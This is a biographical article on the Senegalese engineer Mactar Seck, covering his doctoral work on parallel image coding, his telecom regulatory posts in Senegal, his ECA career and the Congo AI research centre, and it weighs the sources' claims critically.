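# Mactar Seck: career at the UN Economic Commission for Africa

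## The Economic Commission for Africa and the posts Seck held there

Mactar Seck is a Senegalese engineer who worked in telecommunications in France and Senegal before joining the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA). He became chief of its technology and innovation section. In May 2026 ECA marked "more than two decades of distinguished service" with a farewell lecture by Seck.

ECA is one of the UN's five regional commissions and belongs to the UN Secretariat. The UN's Economic and Social Council set it up in 1958 to promote the economic and social development of its member states, according to the ECA vacancy notice *United Nations (UN)* (2019). Its headquarters are in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. It has five subregional offices, in Yaoundé for Central Africa, Niamey for West Africa, Rabat for North Africa, Lusaka for Southern Africa and Kigali for East Africa, according to Seck's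 interview with the journal *Global Africa*, *The ECA is laying the foundations for an African digital economy* (2024). ECA also runs a training institute for economic planners in Dakar. ECA's staff work on macroeconomics, trade, statistics, climate and digital technology, the area in which Seck worked.

### How ECA works without binding power

ECA's staff do research, bring officials together, write draft texts and advise governments that ask for help. ECA cannot make law for African states, so the decisions stay with the governments or with the African Union (AU).

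At ECA's 2025 conference of African finance and planning ministers, Seck presented ECA's research on how taxes on telecommunications and digital services affect growth, internet access and jobs. *Unpacking the ICT tax conundrum* (ECA, 2025) reports that he called the effects mixed. Zambia had raised its taxes and had also seen higher tax receipts, more jobs and a 14.6% increase in broadband penetration, though this does not show that the taxes caused the other changes. The findings were not binding on ministers. In September 2026 ECA was still calling for more balanced taxes on the sector.

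For drafting and convening, a good recent case is the Africa 2035 Digital Implementation Roadmap. It grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that began with summits in 2003 and 2005. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly extended the mandate of that process to 2035. The steps that followed in Africa were these:

1. ECA staff wrote the roadmap, which ties the General Assembly's resolution to the AU's existing strategies and proposes a single reporting framework with common indicators.
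2. ECA and the Ethiopian government invited states, regional bodies, companies and civil society to Addis Ababa on 1 and 2 July 2026 to review the draft. The speakers, as ECA (2026) lists them, included a member of Benin's parliament and an official of Ethiopia's technology ministry.
3. The meeting issued key messages. In these, published by ECA (2026), participants "encourage" states, donors and companies to align their programmes and investments with the resolution, and "recognize" ECA's primary role in monitoring and reporting.
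4. The draft went back for finalization in the light of the participants' comments.

That wording does not oblige any government to spend money or change a law. But ECA did get the reporting role, which matters because it has no other leverage over the states concerned.

A text carries more weight once the AU adopts it. In the 2024 interview, Seck described ECA as in a sense "a think tank" and said that many AU policies had started with ECA or had its strong support. He was speaking about his own employer, and "support" could mean anything from writing the first draft to paying for a meeting.

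Advice to a single government is smaller in scale and easier to trace. In October 2026, Chad moved closer to adopting a national AI strategy with ECA's support, according to ECA's *Technology, Innovation, Connectivity and Infrastructure*. The same month, Chad validated a national data governance strategy, and the Economic Community of Central African States validated a regional framework on the subject.

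### What a section chief can decide

The Executive Secretary, currently Claver Gatete, heads ECA. Hanan Morsy, the Deputy Executive Secretary (Programme), oversees the divisions that do the substantive work, each run by a director. ECA's *Leadership* lists Robert Lisinge as director of the Technology, Innovation, Connectivity and Infrastructure Division, which includes Seck's section. A section chief reports to the director and ranks three steps below the Executive Secretary.

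Two vacancy notices set out what the chief does. ECA's *Chief of Section, Technology and Innovation* invited applications until 15 June 2021, at the UN grade P-5, for people with at least ten years' experience. ECA advertised the post again, under the section's newer name, in a notice written after 31 October 2025. On these terms the chief

- plans and supervises the section's work, recruits its staff and appraises them;
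- commissions studies, organises meetings of experts and finalises reports;
- negotiates technical assistance projects with the governments that pay for them and the governments that receive them;
- represents the section at international meetings.

The chief's authority also has clear limits. In the 2021 notice, the chief acts within authority delegated by the director and gives the director guidance on strategy. The chief prepares the section's budget but only contributes to the programme of work for ECA as a whole. In the later notice, the strategies that the section drafts are "for adoption by African countries and the international community". A chief therefore has considerable influence over what a draft contains and which experts discuss it, but no vote on its adoption.

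### Seck's posts in order

ECA's account of the farewell lecture, the 2024 interview and the biography that the Africa Internet Governance Forum carried in 2025 do not give the year Seck joined ECA. ECA described Seck as having worked on Africa's digital transformation for "more than two decades". That would mean a start before May 2006 if Seck had spent all of that time at ECA, but Seck had also done such work in Senegal. Seck joined ECA no earlier than December 2001, because Seck had previously headed Senegal's telecommunications regulator, which dates from a law of that month.

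ICANNWiki's *Mactar Seck*, an undated entry in a wiki about internet governance, places Seck at workshops on the information society in Rwanda in May 2006, a forum of the UN regional commissions in November 2007 and an ECA meeting in Kigali in October 2010. It does not state whom he represented. A start between 2002 and about 2006 fits all of this evidence but remains an estimate.

The same entry lists Seck's earliest known post at ECA, economic affairs officer at the Subregional Office for Eastern Africa. This is a general UN title for professional staff who do research and advise governments, and it does not imply training as an economist. The last event in the entry is a March 2011 meeting in Mombasa of an East African Community task force on cyber laws, so the description probably dates from that month or later. The biographies do not cover the next ten years or give the date of any move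 from Kigali to headquarters.

The next record of Seck's position is from 1 March 2021, when ECA (2021) interviewed him about a planned AI research centre in Brazzaville, Republic of the Congo. It called him "a key player" in the centre's design within the division for technology, climate change and natural resources. He may still have been an economic affairs officer, but ECA did not give his job title.

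Three months later the post of section chief in that division was open to applicants. The job notice does not show who got it. By 18 July 2022, the date of a video from the Africa Internet Governance Forum in Lilongwe, Malawi, ECA (2022) was calling Seck head of the Innovation and Technology Section. If he won the post through the 2021 competition, he was promoted between mid-June 2021 and July 2022. No source gives the year, and he could have run the section as acting head before a formal appointment.

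ECA next reorganized Seck's section, without changing his rank. In 2021 the section shared its division with one on climate change and another on the green and blue economy. In *Foreword from the Director*, a 2024 text that he signed as chief of section despite its title, Seck described a plan for a separate technology division by 2025 with three sections: digital transformation; science, technology and innovation; and innovation. But in a 2026 vacancy notice for a neighbouring post, ECA lists only two sections in the new division, one for technologies, innovation and digital transformation and one for connectivity and infrastructure. Judging by the names, Seck's section took in the subjects that the plan had divided among three.

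By 24 March 2025, ECA was using Seck's longer title, chief of the Emerging and Frontier Technologies, Innovation and Digital Transformation Section. His speaker biography for the 2025 meeting of the Africa Internet Governance Forum (AfIGF) still gave the old title, most likely because somebody reused an older text. The biography also lists him as ECA's focal point for WSIS and for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy that takes no binding decisions. He held those roles alongside the post of chief.

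| Post | Earliest record | Latest record | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic affairs officer, Subregional Office for Eastern Africa, Kigali | Undated, probably March 2011 or later | Same entry | ICANNWiki |
| Staff member, division for technology, climate change and natural resources (no title given) | 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2021 | ECA interview |
| Chief, Technology and Innovation Section | 18 July 2022 | December 2024; the old title recurs in 2025 | ECA video, Seck interview, AfIGF biography |
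| Coordinator, Digital Centre of Excellence | 2024, before September | 2025 | Seck foreword, AfIGF biography |
| Chief, Emerging and Frontier Technologies, Innovation and Digital Transformation Section | 24 March 2025 | 3 November 2026 | ECA conference story, ECA press release |

### The Digital Centre of Excellence

The centre works on digital identity, digital trade and the digital economy. Much of its programme concerns interoperability, which means making different countries' systems work together so that an office in one country can check an identity document from another.

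Seck's 2024 foreword starts with a more basic problem, the lack of identity documents. By his figure, 470 million people in Africa have none, which shuts them out of healthcare, social protection, schooling and financial services. The centre's programme therefore joins digital identity to civil registration, the official recording of events such as births and deaths. It also promotes digital public goods, such as open software that any government can reuse. ECA was meanwhile working with the AU, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and other UN offices on a blueprint for digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which public services run. Each country could adapt the blueprint to its own needs.

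Seck said such infrastructure returns 32 dollars for every dollar invested. He gave no source or period for the figure, so it is hard to assess. The foreword states aims but names no country whose systems the centre had already connected to another country's.

ECA's 2026 description of the division lists two sections, and the centre is not one of them. The centre looks more like a programme that Seck coordinated as chief than a separate office.

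### The farewell and the question of a successor

ECA's *Mactar's Farewell Lecture Agenda* outlines a two-hour afternoon event that Lisinge opened. The agenda itself is undated, but its file name includes "May 5", and ECA lists the video under 19 May 2026. Most likely, the lecture took place on 5 May and the recording went online two weeks later. ECA said the event marked the end of Seck's service but did not give his last working day.

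ECA's public events through the summer give no sign of a new chief. Afework Temtime, who joined ECA in 2000, was the section's most visible member. ITU's *Afework Temtime* (2026), a biography dated 10 June, describes him as an economic affairs officer in the section. ECA listed him and the programme coordinator, Bahta Bekele, as the contacts in the section for the July consultation on the roadmap. In August Temtime opened a webinar on digital money, again as an economic affairs officer, according to ECA's *Celebrating World Fintech Day* (2026). He may have been standing in for a chief, but ECA did not call him one.

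On 3 November 2026, six months after the lecture, Seck moderated a session for AI innovators at the Africa Internet Governance Forum in Accra, Ghana. In its press release, ECA called him "ECA Chief of Emerging, and Frontier Technologies, Innovation and Digital Transformation". He may have stayed in the post after the lecture, or come back for the forum under a title that ECA had not updated. Lisinge, the director, opened the same session, so a simple mistake about who runs the section is somewhat less likely. Seck's departure date is therefore uncertain, and he is the last person ECA is known to have named as chief.

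## Doctoral research in France and telecommunications posts in Senegal

Seck trained in electronics before working in telecommunications policy. He defended his doctoral thesis in electronics at the University of Metz, in north-eastern France, on 10 December 1993. The research was a joint project of the city's national engineering school and TDF-C2R, the broadcasting and radio research centre of TéléDiffusion de France (TDF). TDF was part of the France Télécom group. Seck worked at the centre from 1991 to 1993, according to ICANNWiki. Arnaud Laprévote, who ran its laboratory for digital electronics and neural networks, supervised the industrial side of the thesis.

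### Sending pictures over a slow line

Seck (1993), in *Conception et réalisation d'une machine parallèle de codage d'images à bas débit*, set out to build a cheap prototype that could send still pictures of modest quality over a very slow line, initially for remote surveillance. A black-and-white image of 512×512 points with 256 shades of grey takes up 256 kilobytes and took 32 seconds to send over one channel of ISDN, the digital telephone network of the time. Seck wanted to send two images a second. Even at 256×256 points, doing so over one channel would require compressing the data to about a sixteenth of its size.

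TDF-C2R already had a compression algorithm, which J. Baina had described in a Metz thesis the year before. Seck's job was mainly to make it fast, first by dividing the work among several processors and then by moving the slowest parts into dedicated circuits. The algorithm has five steps:

1. It cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 points. A 256×256 image gives 1,024 blocks.
2. The discrete cosine transform turns the 64 brightness values in a block into 64 coefficients, which measure how strongly the brightness varies at different spatial frequencies. For a patch of plain wall, the first coefficient, which reflects the average brightness, holds nearly all the information and the others are close to zero.
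3. A classification step compares each block with thresholds found by experiment, to decide which coefficients matter most to the eye.
4. The algorithm keeps short runs of three or five coefficients, called vectors, and drops the rest.
5. Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the address of the nearest entry in a dictionary of typical vectors. The receiver has the same dictionary, so it can look up the entry and reverse the transform.

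The last step replaces five 8-bit coefficients, 40 bits in total, with an 8-bit address in a dictionary of 256 entries. As a result, the receiver gets an approximation of the picture.

The dictionary comes from sample vectors. In one method that Seck described, the programmer starts with the average of all the samples and splits it into two slightly different vectors. The programmer then groups each sample with the nearer vector, and the average of each group becomes a new entry. The procedure is repeated until the dictionary reaches the desired size.

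Finding the nearest entry takes the most computation, because the machine has to compare every vector with the whole dictionary. Comparing one five-coefficient vector with 256 entries takes 1,280 multiplications and 2,304 additions. Seck estimated that the search needed 1.95 million multiplications for a 256×256 image, compared with 1.05 million for the transform.

### Timings on a network of transputers

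The transputer was a chip that the British company Inmos designed for parallel computing. It combined a processor, a small memory and four high-speed links that let engineers wire many transputers together. Each transputer worked on data in its own memory and exchanged messages with its neighbours. Seck used the T800 model and timed the coding of a 256×256 image with dictionaries of three sizes.

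| Dictionary entries | Transform, one transputer (s) | Dictionary search, one transputer (s) | Total, one transputer (s) | Total, five in a ring (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.08 | 6.5 | 20.87 | 4.79 | 4.35 |
| 64 | 14.08 | 25.19 | 39.56 | 9.29 | 4.26 |
| 256 | 14.08 | 97.82 | 112.19 | 29.84 | 3.76 |

The speed-up is the time on one transputer divided by the time on several. The ideal with five transputers would be 5, so a speed-up of 3.76 is an efficiency of 75%.

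Before the ring, Seck tried a pipeline of three transputers. The first computed the transform, the second classified the blocks and the third searched the dictionary. With 256 dictionary entries, the image still took 98.97 seconds because the third transputer had nearly all the work. Seck then sent the blocks three at a time to reduce the number of messages, and reported an efficiency of 79%. On three transputers that would mean about 47 seconds, less than half the time the third had spent on the search alone. He did not explain how larger packets could have saved so much time, and the 79% figure is hard to accept as it stands.

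In the ring, every transputer ran the same program on its own part of the image. Seck attributed the remaining loss to the time spent on messages and to an uneven load. The load was uneven because some parts of an image take longer to code than others, and nobody knew in advance which ones, so some transputers sat idle while others finished. A tree-shaped network was slower, at 34.10 seconds. Seck also tried a "farm", where a master assigns a new block to whichever transputer is free. It roughly matched the ring with the two smaller dictionaries, but his timings left out the time needed to put the finished blocks back in order.

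The ring took almost 30 seconds per image, about sixty times the target time. Seck partly blamed the transputer, which he called "technologiquement dépassé" (technologically outdated), and wrote that some newer processors performed at least ten times better. He also thought the transputer community was too small to offer good technical support. He kept the chip because it suited a parallel design, and he expected the design to work with other processors that had similar links.

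### Two dedicated boards

The first board sat on the link between two transputers and transformed the blocks as they passed. At the faster of two link speeds, transforming the whole image took 0.15 seconds instead of 14.09, and transmission took up more than half of the 0.15 seconds. The board lost precision because it computed each coefficient to 12 bits and then truncated it to eight.

With the large dictionary, this hundredfold speedup made little difference to the total time. The transform had taken 14.09 of the 112.19 seconds, so cutting it to 0.15 would leave about 98. Seck found the same in a test on two transputers, where the board reduced the total from 79.61 to 78.57 seconds with 256 entries. With 16 entries, where the transform was most of the work, the board halved the total from 11.26 to 5.57 seconds.

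So the laboratory also designed a circuit for the dictionary search. To keep it simple, the engineers measured the distance between two vectors by adding up the absolute differences between their coefficients:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₖ − yₖ|

This needs no multiplication. Sixteen identical modules each compared the incoming vector with one dictionary entry, so a dictionary of 256 entries took sixteen rounds. To find the smallest distance, the modules compared their results bit by bit, starting with the highest. If the remaining distances differed at a bit, those with a 1 were eliminated. In Seck's example, the distances are 1207, 404, 418 and 407. The comparison eliminates 1207 at the bit worth 1024, 418 at the bit worth 32, and 407 at the bit worth 2, which leaves 404.

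Seck reported results for 16 and 64 entries, but not for 256. With 64 entries, the search time fell from 25.19 to 0.379 seconds. The total on two transputers fell much less, from 21.21 to 15.72 seconds, because software still had to compute the transform. With 16 entries, the quantiser increased the total from 11.26 to 15.37 seconds, presumably because the two transputers had previously shared the transform and one of them now did all of it.

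The final design linked both boards in a chain from a camera to a screen. Seck wrote that it met the target of two images a second, which may be right, but he gave no timing for the complete machine. His timings for the separate steps, using a 64-entry dictionary, add up to about 1.6 seconds an image. The steps could overlap, but classification alone took 0.74 seconds on one transputer. To reach half a second an image, Seck would also have had to split that step among several transputers, which the design allowed. He also reported no compression ratio or measure of picture quality, so the thesis is much better evidence of the speed of the parts than of how well the whole machine worked.

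In his conclusion, Seck proposed replacing the quantiser's programmable chips with a custom-made chip. He thought the machine could also be used in industrial process control, fault detection and medicine.

### The patent applications

A notice from TDF at the front of the thesis lists two patent applications. The first, which TDF had filed in its own name, covered an image-processing system and its use in compressing images or automatically focusing a video camera. TDF was still filing the second, for the quantiser. Seck left some technical details of the boards out of the thesis because of these applications.

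According to the biography AfIGF published in 2025, Seck holds "a European patent on data/image compression systems". This description best fits the first application, and a company can generally extend a first filing to Europe within a year. But the biography does not give the patent's number, title or date, so it is unclear whether either application became the European patent. If the first one did, TDF was probably the owner and Seck one of the inventors.

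### Sonatel and the High Council of Industry

In 1994 Seck became a researcher at Sonatel, Senegal's national telecommunications operator. He became head of forecasting and innovation there in 1995 and ran the teleservices department from 1996 to 1998, according to ICANNWiki. Teleservices are services that a company delivers to customers over telecommunications lines.

Sonatel changed a great deal in those four years. The state had created it in 1985 as a public company with a monopoly (Iyok, 2009, *Les politiques de réformes des télécommunications au Sénégal*). In 1996 a new law gave regulation to the ministry and separated it from the running of networks. Sonatel launched internet and mobile services the same year. In 1997 the government privatised the company. The Swedish-American consortium Telia had made the best offer, but it and the government could not agree on the length of the concession,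 and a France Télécom subsidiary bought 33% of the shares for 70 billion CFA francs. The sale meant that Seck was once more working for a company tied to the group where he had done his doctorate, though nothing suggests he had a part in it.

Seck won the President of Senegal's Grand Prix for science and innovation in 1996, according to the AfIGF biography. The biography does not name the winning work, but the date makes the image-coding machine an obvious candidate. It also lists Seck as a member of Senegal's academy of sciences and technology, without giving a date.

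In 1998 Seck became executive secretary of the High Council of Industry. There is little record of his own work there, but the council soon had to deal with teleservices, the subject he had handled at Sonatel. *Survey on the Penetration Of Information and Communication Technologies in Senegal* (2002), by OSIRIS, a Senegalese group that follows digital policy, recounts the episode. In July 1999 the government declared that it wanted to make Senegal an emerging country in teleservices. Sofeg, a Canadian firm, studied the market with a partner, Télécomplus, and Senegalese experts severely criticised their study at a forum that December. The communication minister then set up a committee, chaired by the High Council of Industry, to supervise a revision.

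The 2000 election campaign interrupted the work, and the next government abandoned it. OSIRIS's account does not mention Seck. He would have been a natural choice to handle the work if he was still the council's executive secretary, but the date he left is unknown.

### Director-general of the telecommunications regulator

By September 2002 Seck was head of the Agence de Régulation des Télécommunications (ART), Senegal's new regulator. The best evidence is a letter he signed as its director-general in Dakar on 13 September, which ITU's secretary-general, Utsumi (2002), forwarded to member states in *Candidacy for the Post of Member of the Radio Regulations Board*. In the letter Seck put forward Makhtar Fall, ART's head of radiocommunications, for the board, which deals with the application of the international radio rules. Seck also attended the Marrakesh conference for which he had written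 the letter, according to ICANNWiki.

The telecommunications laws of 1972 and 1996 had organised a state monopoly, while the code of 27 December 2001, which created ART, set rules for competition, according to ART's *Termes de references du Conseil Scientifique Internationnal* (2005). The agency opened in March 2002. Mottin-Sylla (2002), in *Participation de la société civile sénégalaise à la formulation des politiques*, describes its main duties. Under the code, ART had to

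- monitor how operators applied the law, treat them equally and punish violations;
- manage radio frequencies and telephone numbers;
- approve the terms on which operators connected to each other's networks;
- settle disputes between operators, service providers and the state, and examine complaints from consumer organisations;
- advise the president and the government, and represent Senegal in international bodies, as Seck did with the nomination.

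The code also required ART to contribute to universal service, meaning basic telephone access for everyone. By the end of 2001, Sonatel had connected only 862 of the country's roughly 30,000 rural localities. ART had about thirty employees for all of its duties, 40% of them technical staff.

Seck was now responsible for regulating his former employer. Sonatel still had a monopoly on the fixed network and far more market power than Sentel, the only other mobile operator. ART planned to revise Sonatel's obligations, expand mobile and rural telephony, and later legalise voice calls over the internet. Companies in the sector had formed an association at ART's request in April 2002 so that the agency could consult them on new rules.

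But ART could not yet use all its powers. According to Mottin-Sylla, some of the necessary legal texts were missing in 2002, which delayed the allocation of frequencies and the approval of a third mobile operator. The government issued the decree on ART's organisation and operation only on 17 February 2003. Iyok reports that a third operator, Expresso, did not start service until January 2009.

ART was also not fully independent of the government. It had its own legal personality and budget, but according to Mottin-Sylla, the president's office controlled digital policy as a whole. ART's successor became an independent administrative authority only under a 2011 law, according to SenePlus' *À l'instar de Wade et Sall, Diomaye remet en cause l'indépendance*, a 2024 opinion piece. The piece is a polemic against how presidents appoint the regulator's head, but the 2011 change in legal status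 supports part of its case. In Seck's time, a director-general who wanted to act against the president's wishes would have had little legal protection.

The exact dates of Seck's tenure are unknown. He cannot have run the agency before it opened in March 2002, and he had left by 12 April 2005, when Malick Guèye opened a conference as director-general, according to ART. Without closer dates, it is hard to credit Seck with particular decisions. Fall's nomination is the only official act in the known documents that he signed. The most important change of the period, the end of Sonatel's monopoly, came on 20 July 2004, according to Simard's *Senegal*, a short note for ITU. Either Seck or Guèye may have been in charge at the time.

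## From internet policy to AI governance

Seck had worked on internet law and digital services for about ten years before his first known work on AI, in 2021. Most of his later remarks on AI concern electricity, internet access, data and common rules, which were already on his agenda. The main new project was an AI research centre in Brazzaville.

### The subjects that came before AI

In 2011 Seck attended an East African Community meeting on cyber laws, but there is no record of what he contributed. These laws cover matters like electronic contracts, computer crime and personal data. Neighbouring states have good reason to write them together, since a company in Kenya can hardly rely on an electronic signature that a court in Uganda may reject.

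By late 2024, when ECA hosted a meeting on internet governance in Addis Ababa, Seck was ECA's focal point for WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum. The year he took on these roles is unknown.

ECA was also working on digital identity and trade by then. It says it began supporting Ethiopia's digital identity programme in 2019. During the COVID-19 pandemic it set up a platform on which African states could buy masks, ventilators and vaccines directly. Seck said in 2024 that another platform, for trade within the African Continental Free Trade Area, had supplied fertiliser to several countries during the crisis caused by the war in Ukraine. He spoke of what "we" had done and did not describe his own part.

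AI then became a topic in the same meetings. In July 2023, ECA brought representatives of 32 states to Cape Town to prepare Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. The subjects included AI regulation. A 2024 agreement between ECA and Google covered AI policy research, cybersecurity, digital skills and online trade.

The emphasis on harmonised law also carried over. In 2024 Seck wanted coherent rules that would make the continent "a unified digital space". *Electricity, Infrastructure, and Inclusion* (Benamara, 2025) reported that in 2025 he called for common rules on infrastructure sharing, cross-border payments and cybersecurity. ECA took the same approach to AI when it supported the AU's continental AI strategy.

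Seck called data "the new oil" and said that managing it well could create jobs and protect Africa's digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over its data, infrastructure and rules. AI gave data rules a second purpose, because data also determines how well an AI system works. At a panel in Zimbabwe in March 2024, the economist Sandra Makumbirofa said that developers train AI models without African data, so Africans cannot use the models as efficiently as they might. ECA's *Africa needs effective policies and infrastructure to prosper from artificial intelligence* (2024), which reports the panel, does not mention Seck, but Makumbirofa's point explains why work on data governance led so easily to work on AI.

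### Why ECA chose Congo

Seck explained the choice of the Republic of the Congo in the interview that ECA published on 1 March 2021. He said ECA already had a special relationship with the country and had set up an information platform there for the COVID-19 response. He also cited the government's leadership during the pandemic, a "progressive university environment" and the vision of President Denis Sassou Nguesso.

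These are mostly reasons to expect a cooperative government. Seck did not mention any existing AI research in Congo or compare the country with other possible hosts. ECA had also picked the host before settling the work programme and research areas, which Seck said were still to come. He promised a centre that would serve the whole continent, seek partnerships with major AI institutes abroad and help with the ethical issues of AI.

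ECA planned to sign an agreement with the government that week at a regional forum in Brazzaville. The memorandum of understanding is dated 4 March 2021, according to a later decree in the Journal officiel de la République du Congo (2025), the country's official gazette. The UN Industrial Development Organization and ITU were partners in the project from the start. ECA later listed UNESCO and the Jack Ma Foundation as supporters.

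ECA also held a validation workshop, where participants reviewed the centre's strategy document. Seck said the centre would study the "legal, ethical, economic and societal implications" of AI and develop its own tools and products. Digital Watch's *ECA plans to establish AI research center in Congo Brazzaville* is undated but describes the centre as still being set up and Seck as an economic affairs officer.

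In August 2021 the government and ECA's working group spent five days in Brazzaville reviewing progress. They expected the first online course in the first quarter of 2022 and hoped the premises would be ready by then, according to the AI news site ActuIA.

### The launch and the first promises

Prime Minister Anatole Collinet Makosso inaugurated the African Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence on 24 February 2022 at Denis Sassou-N'Guesso University in Kintélé, outside Brazzaville. ECA (2022) announced that the centre "goes operational" and that ECA and its partners were funding it.

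Seck's account was more cautious. In an interview with the French broadcaster franceinfo, he said the online courses had begun, but bachelor's, master's and doctoral teaching would start the following year. The centre had an e-learning platform that could take 10,000 students at once. Research was to begin once high-performance computers arrived. ActuIA's *Congo*, which quotes the interview, already calls him head of ECA's technology and innovation section. If the article appeared soon after the launch, as its wording suggests, he held that post some months before ECA used the title in the July 2022 video.

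ECA's statements from that week conflict on whether the degrees were already available. On 23 February, ECA wrote that a master's degree in AI and data science "is available" at the centre, but two days later it wrote that the centre "will also offer" master's programmes. Seck's version fits the second statement, which is more believable because the computers had not arrived. The figure of 10,000 is the platform's capacity, not a count of people enrolled.

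Congolese authorities planned at least six research projects for the 2022–2023 academic year. The list in Voice of Nigeria's *Congo launches first Artificial Intelligence research centre* names broad fields, including neural networks, computer vision and robotics, but no specific research questions.

A month after the launch, the Journal officiel de la République du Congo (2022) printed a list of tasks that included drafting the terms of reference for setting up the centre, choosing the fields of training and providing the means to build it. The gazette can print texts weeks after they are signed, so officials may have drawn up the list before February. Even so, the list is hard to reconcile with a centre in full operation.

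Vera Songwe, then ECA's Executive Secretary, and Julie Owono, who ran the campaign group Internet Without Borders, were both central to the launch but had doubts about the conditions around it. Songwe said that Congo urgently needed fast, affordable broadband. Owono agreed and asked for "real resources" for research and for training in engineering and mathematics, to go beyond the publicity of announcements.

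### The centre since 2022

Congo did not legally create the centre until 23 May 2024, more than two years after its inauguration, when a law made it a public body with a scientific and technical purpose. In *Congo : un centre pour promouvoir la recherche sur l’intelligence artificielle en Afrique* (Droits africains des affaires, 2024), the law professor Yvette Rachel Kalieu Elongo welcomed the ambition but wrote that the centre still had to become operational, which she hoped would not take long. She was writing about the law and may not have known that courses were already under way.

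A decree of 2 July 2025 approved the centre's statutes. Under them, the centre's duties include proposing national AI strategies, running certified courses, supporting start-ups and giving researchers from across Africa access to advanced laboratories. They also include research on cybersecurity, telecommunications and personal data protection, subjects Seck worked on earlier in his career.

ECA helped found the centre, but the statutes give it little control. It has one of the nine votes on the governing board, and the other eight belong to representatives of the presidency, the prime minister's office and Congolese ministries. The board decides on the budget, the programme and the pay scale by simple majority. The Council of Ministers appoints the director-general, whom the digital economy minister nominates. Neither the AU nor any other African government has a seat. The centre is open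 to the continent's researchers, as Seck had promised, but it is a Congolese state body. If it has underperformed, Seck had few means of correcting it as a section chief in Addis Ababa.

In September 2025, at a forum in Xiamen, China, the digital economy minister, Léon Juste Ibombo, again announced the centre's creation. According to TechAfrica News' *Congo Showcases Digital Infrastructure Gains and AI Ambitions in Xiamen* (2025), a new partner, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, would help develop the centre, and a joint AI laboratory and training programmes would follow.

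By April 2026 Russia had committed to pay for the project's third and fourth phases by converting Congolese debt into development spending through the bank Sberbank. Officials still had to complete technical and administrative checks before Russia released the money. Congo had also signed a memorandum with Russia's Higher School of Economics, and the two sides expected to draw up a three-year plan for advanced training and research. According to TechAfrica News' *Congo and Russia Strengthen Digital and AI Cooperation During High-Level Meeting* (2026), training programmes would be rolled out once the project was complete.

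There is little evidence of staff at the centre. Africa On Air's *Eric Armel N’Doumba, President of the African Centre for Research* names the centre's president and mentions four training programmes, for audiences that include primary school pupils. The public accounts from ECA, the ministry and the press give no staff numbers, annual budget or enrolment, and they name no research papers or products from the centre. Its researchers may have published work that these accounts leave out. But ECA's project page, *AI Research Center, Congo Brazaville*, lists only one result specific to the centre, its launch.

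In 2024, Seck still listed the centre among ECA's achievements. He said ECA had established it two years earlier to develop Africa's intellectual capacity in fields such as agriculture and health, but he gave no example of its work. On the available evidence, the centre has a legal basis, a campus and some online teaching, but its research programme is still only planned.

### Electricity and skills first

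Seck's view of what Africa needs before it can benefit from AI changed little between 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 interview he began with internet access. Only 38% of Africans were online, up from 2.6% in 2000. The share in rural areas was 25%, and the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. He wanted governments to train young people in AI and to attract private investment in networks, with the state acting as a facilitator.

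"Everything starts with electricity," Seck told Benamara at the GITEX Africa technology fair in 2025, arguing that AI and data centres both need reliable power. He proposed that countries pool their supply, as Nigeria already does by selling electricity to its neighbours, and develop solar, wind, hydrogen and nuclear power.

This argument is stronger for building AI than for using it. A nurse with a charged phone and a connection can use a model that runs in a data centre on another continent. But in 2024 Seck said that Africa should move "from being a simple consumer to becoming a producer", which would require local computing power and engineers. He pointed to Nigeria's film industry as evidence that the continent could create digital products people wanted.

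His interviewers at *Global Africa* asked how states could claim sovereignty if they could not produce the infrastructure of the digital economy. Seck conceded much of the point, saying that Africa had 0.1% of the world's digital platforms and less than 1% of its technology research. Yet he was confident that Africa could claim digital sovereignty by 2030, the deadline for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He did not say what share of platforms, research or data storage would be enough, so nobody can properly test the prediction, but six years looks very short given his own figures.

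ECA wanted the Brazzaville centre to help Africa own its digital tools, but Congo has since turned to China for a laboratory and to Russia for money, which shows how hard that goal is to reach. Whether foreign finance brings foreign control depends on who owns the equipment and the data, and the reports of the two partnerships do not cover ownership.

### Regulation and the case for a safety institute

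In the same interview, Seck said that ECA saw a "need to avoid overly strict regulations" that could hold back innovation in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology, but he gave no example of such a regulation. He also said that ECA was helping countries develop the legal frameworks they needed to protect themselves.

Others in Africa have put more weight on the dangers. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that weak institutions, limited infrastructure and dependence on foreign powers make the risks of AI especially acute on the continent. It covers deepfakes in elections, surveillance, cybercrime, unreliable results from models trained on Western data, job losses in outsourced office work and environmental harm from data centres.

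The proposal has five parts:

- a human rights basis for AI governance, to protect the most vulnerable people;
- an African AI Safety Institute for research, testing and policy, since no African country had one at the time;
- public education about AI;
- early warning systems, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security.

Seck could accept most of this without contradicting himself. An institute that tests models does not restrict anyone, and its findings could help governments avoid clumsy rules. The main disagreement is about order, since Seck put power, networks and skills first, while the proposal calls for testing capacity now. The case for testing now is strong where people already use imported systems, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Hausa can do harm whether or not Nigeria has enough data centres. The main argument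 for Seck's order is money, since a government that cannot power its clinics may reasonably fund that before a testing laboratory. A shared institute would cost each country less, and Seck himself recommended pooling for electricity.

### The claim that cybercrime equals 10% of GDP

To show why network security mattered, Seck said in 2024 that "Cybercrime represents 10% of Africa's GDP". He did not name a study or year, or explain whether the figure meant stolen money, the cost of repairs or lost growth.

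Africa's GDP was a little under 3 trillion dollars in 2024, so 10% would be nearly 300 billion dollars a year. That is over one and a half times the 180 billion dollars that Seck, in the same interview, expected the continent's whole digital economy to be worth by 2025. Losses that large are not strictly impossible, since cybercrime also hits banks, ministries and factories outside the digital sector, but without a published method the 10% figure is not credible as an estimate of annual losses. Cybercrime can still be a serious problem at a small fraction of that amount.

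Some of the figures for the benefits of AI are also doubtful. In 2021 Seck said that AI could generate up to 4.3 billion dollars for Africa within five years. ECA's report of the 2024 panel put the potential at 1.2 trillion dollars by 2030, almost 280 times as much. The first figure may refer to sales by AI companies and the second to the effect on the whole economy, which would explain part of the difference. But ECA also equated the 1.2 trillion with a 5.6% increase in Africa's GDP, which would be right only if GDP were about 21 trillion dollars, roughly seven times its actual size.

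### The farewell lecture

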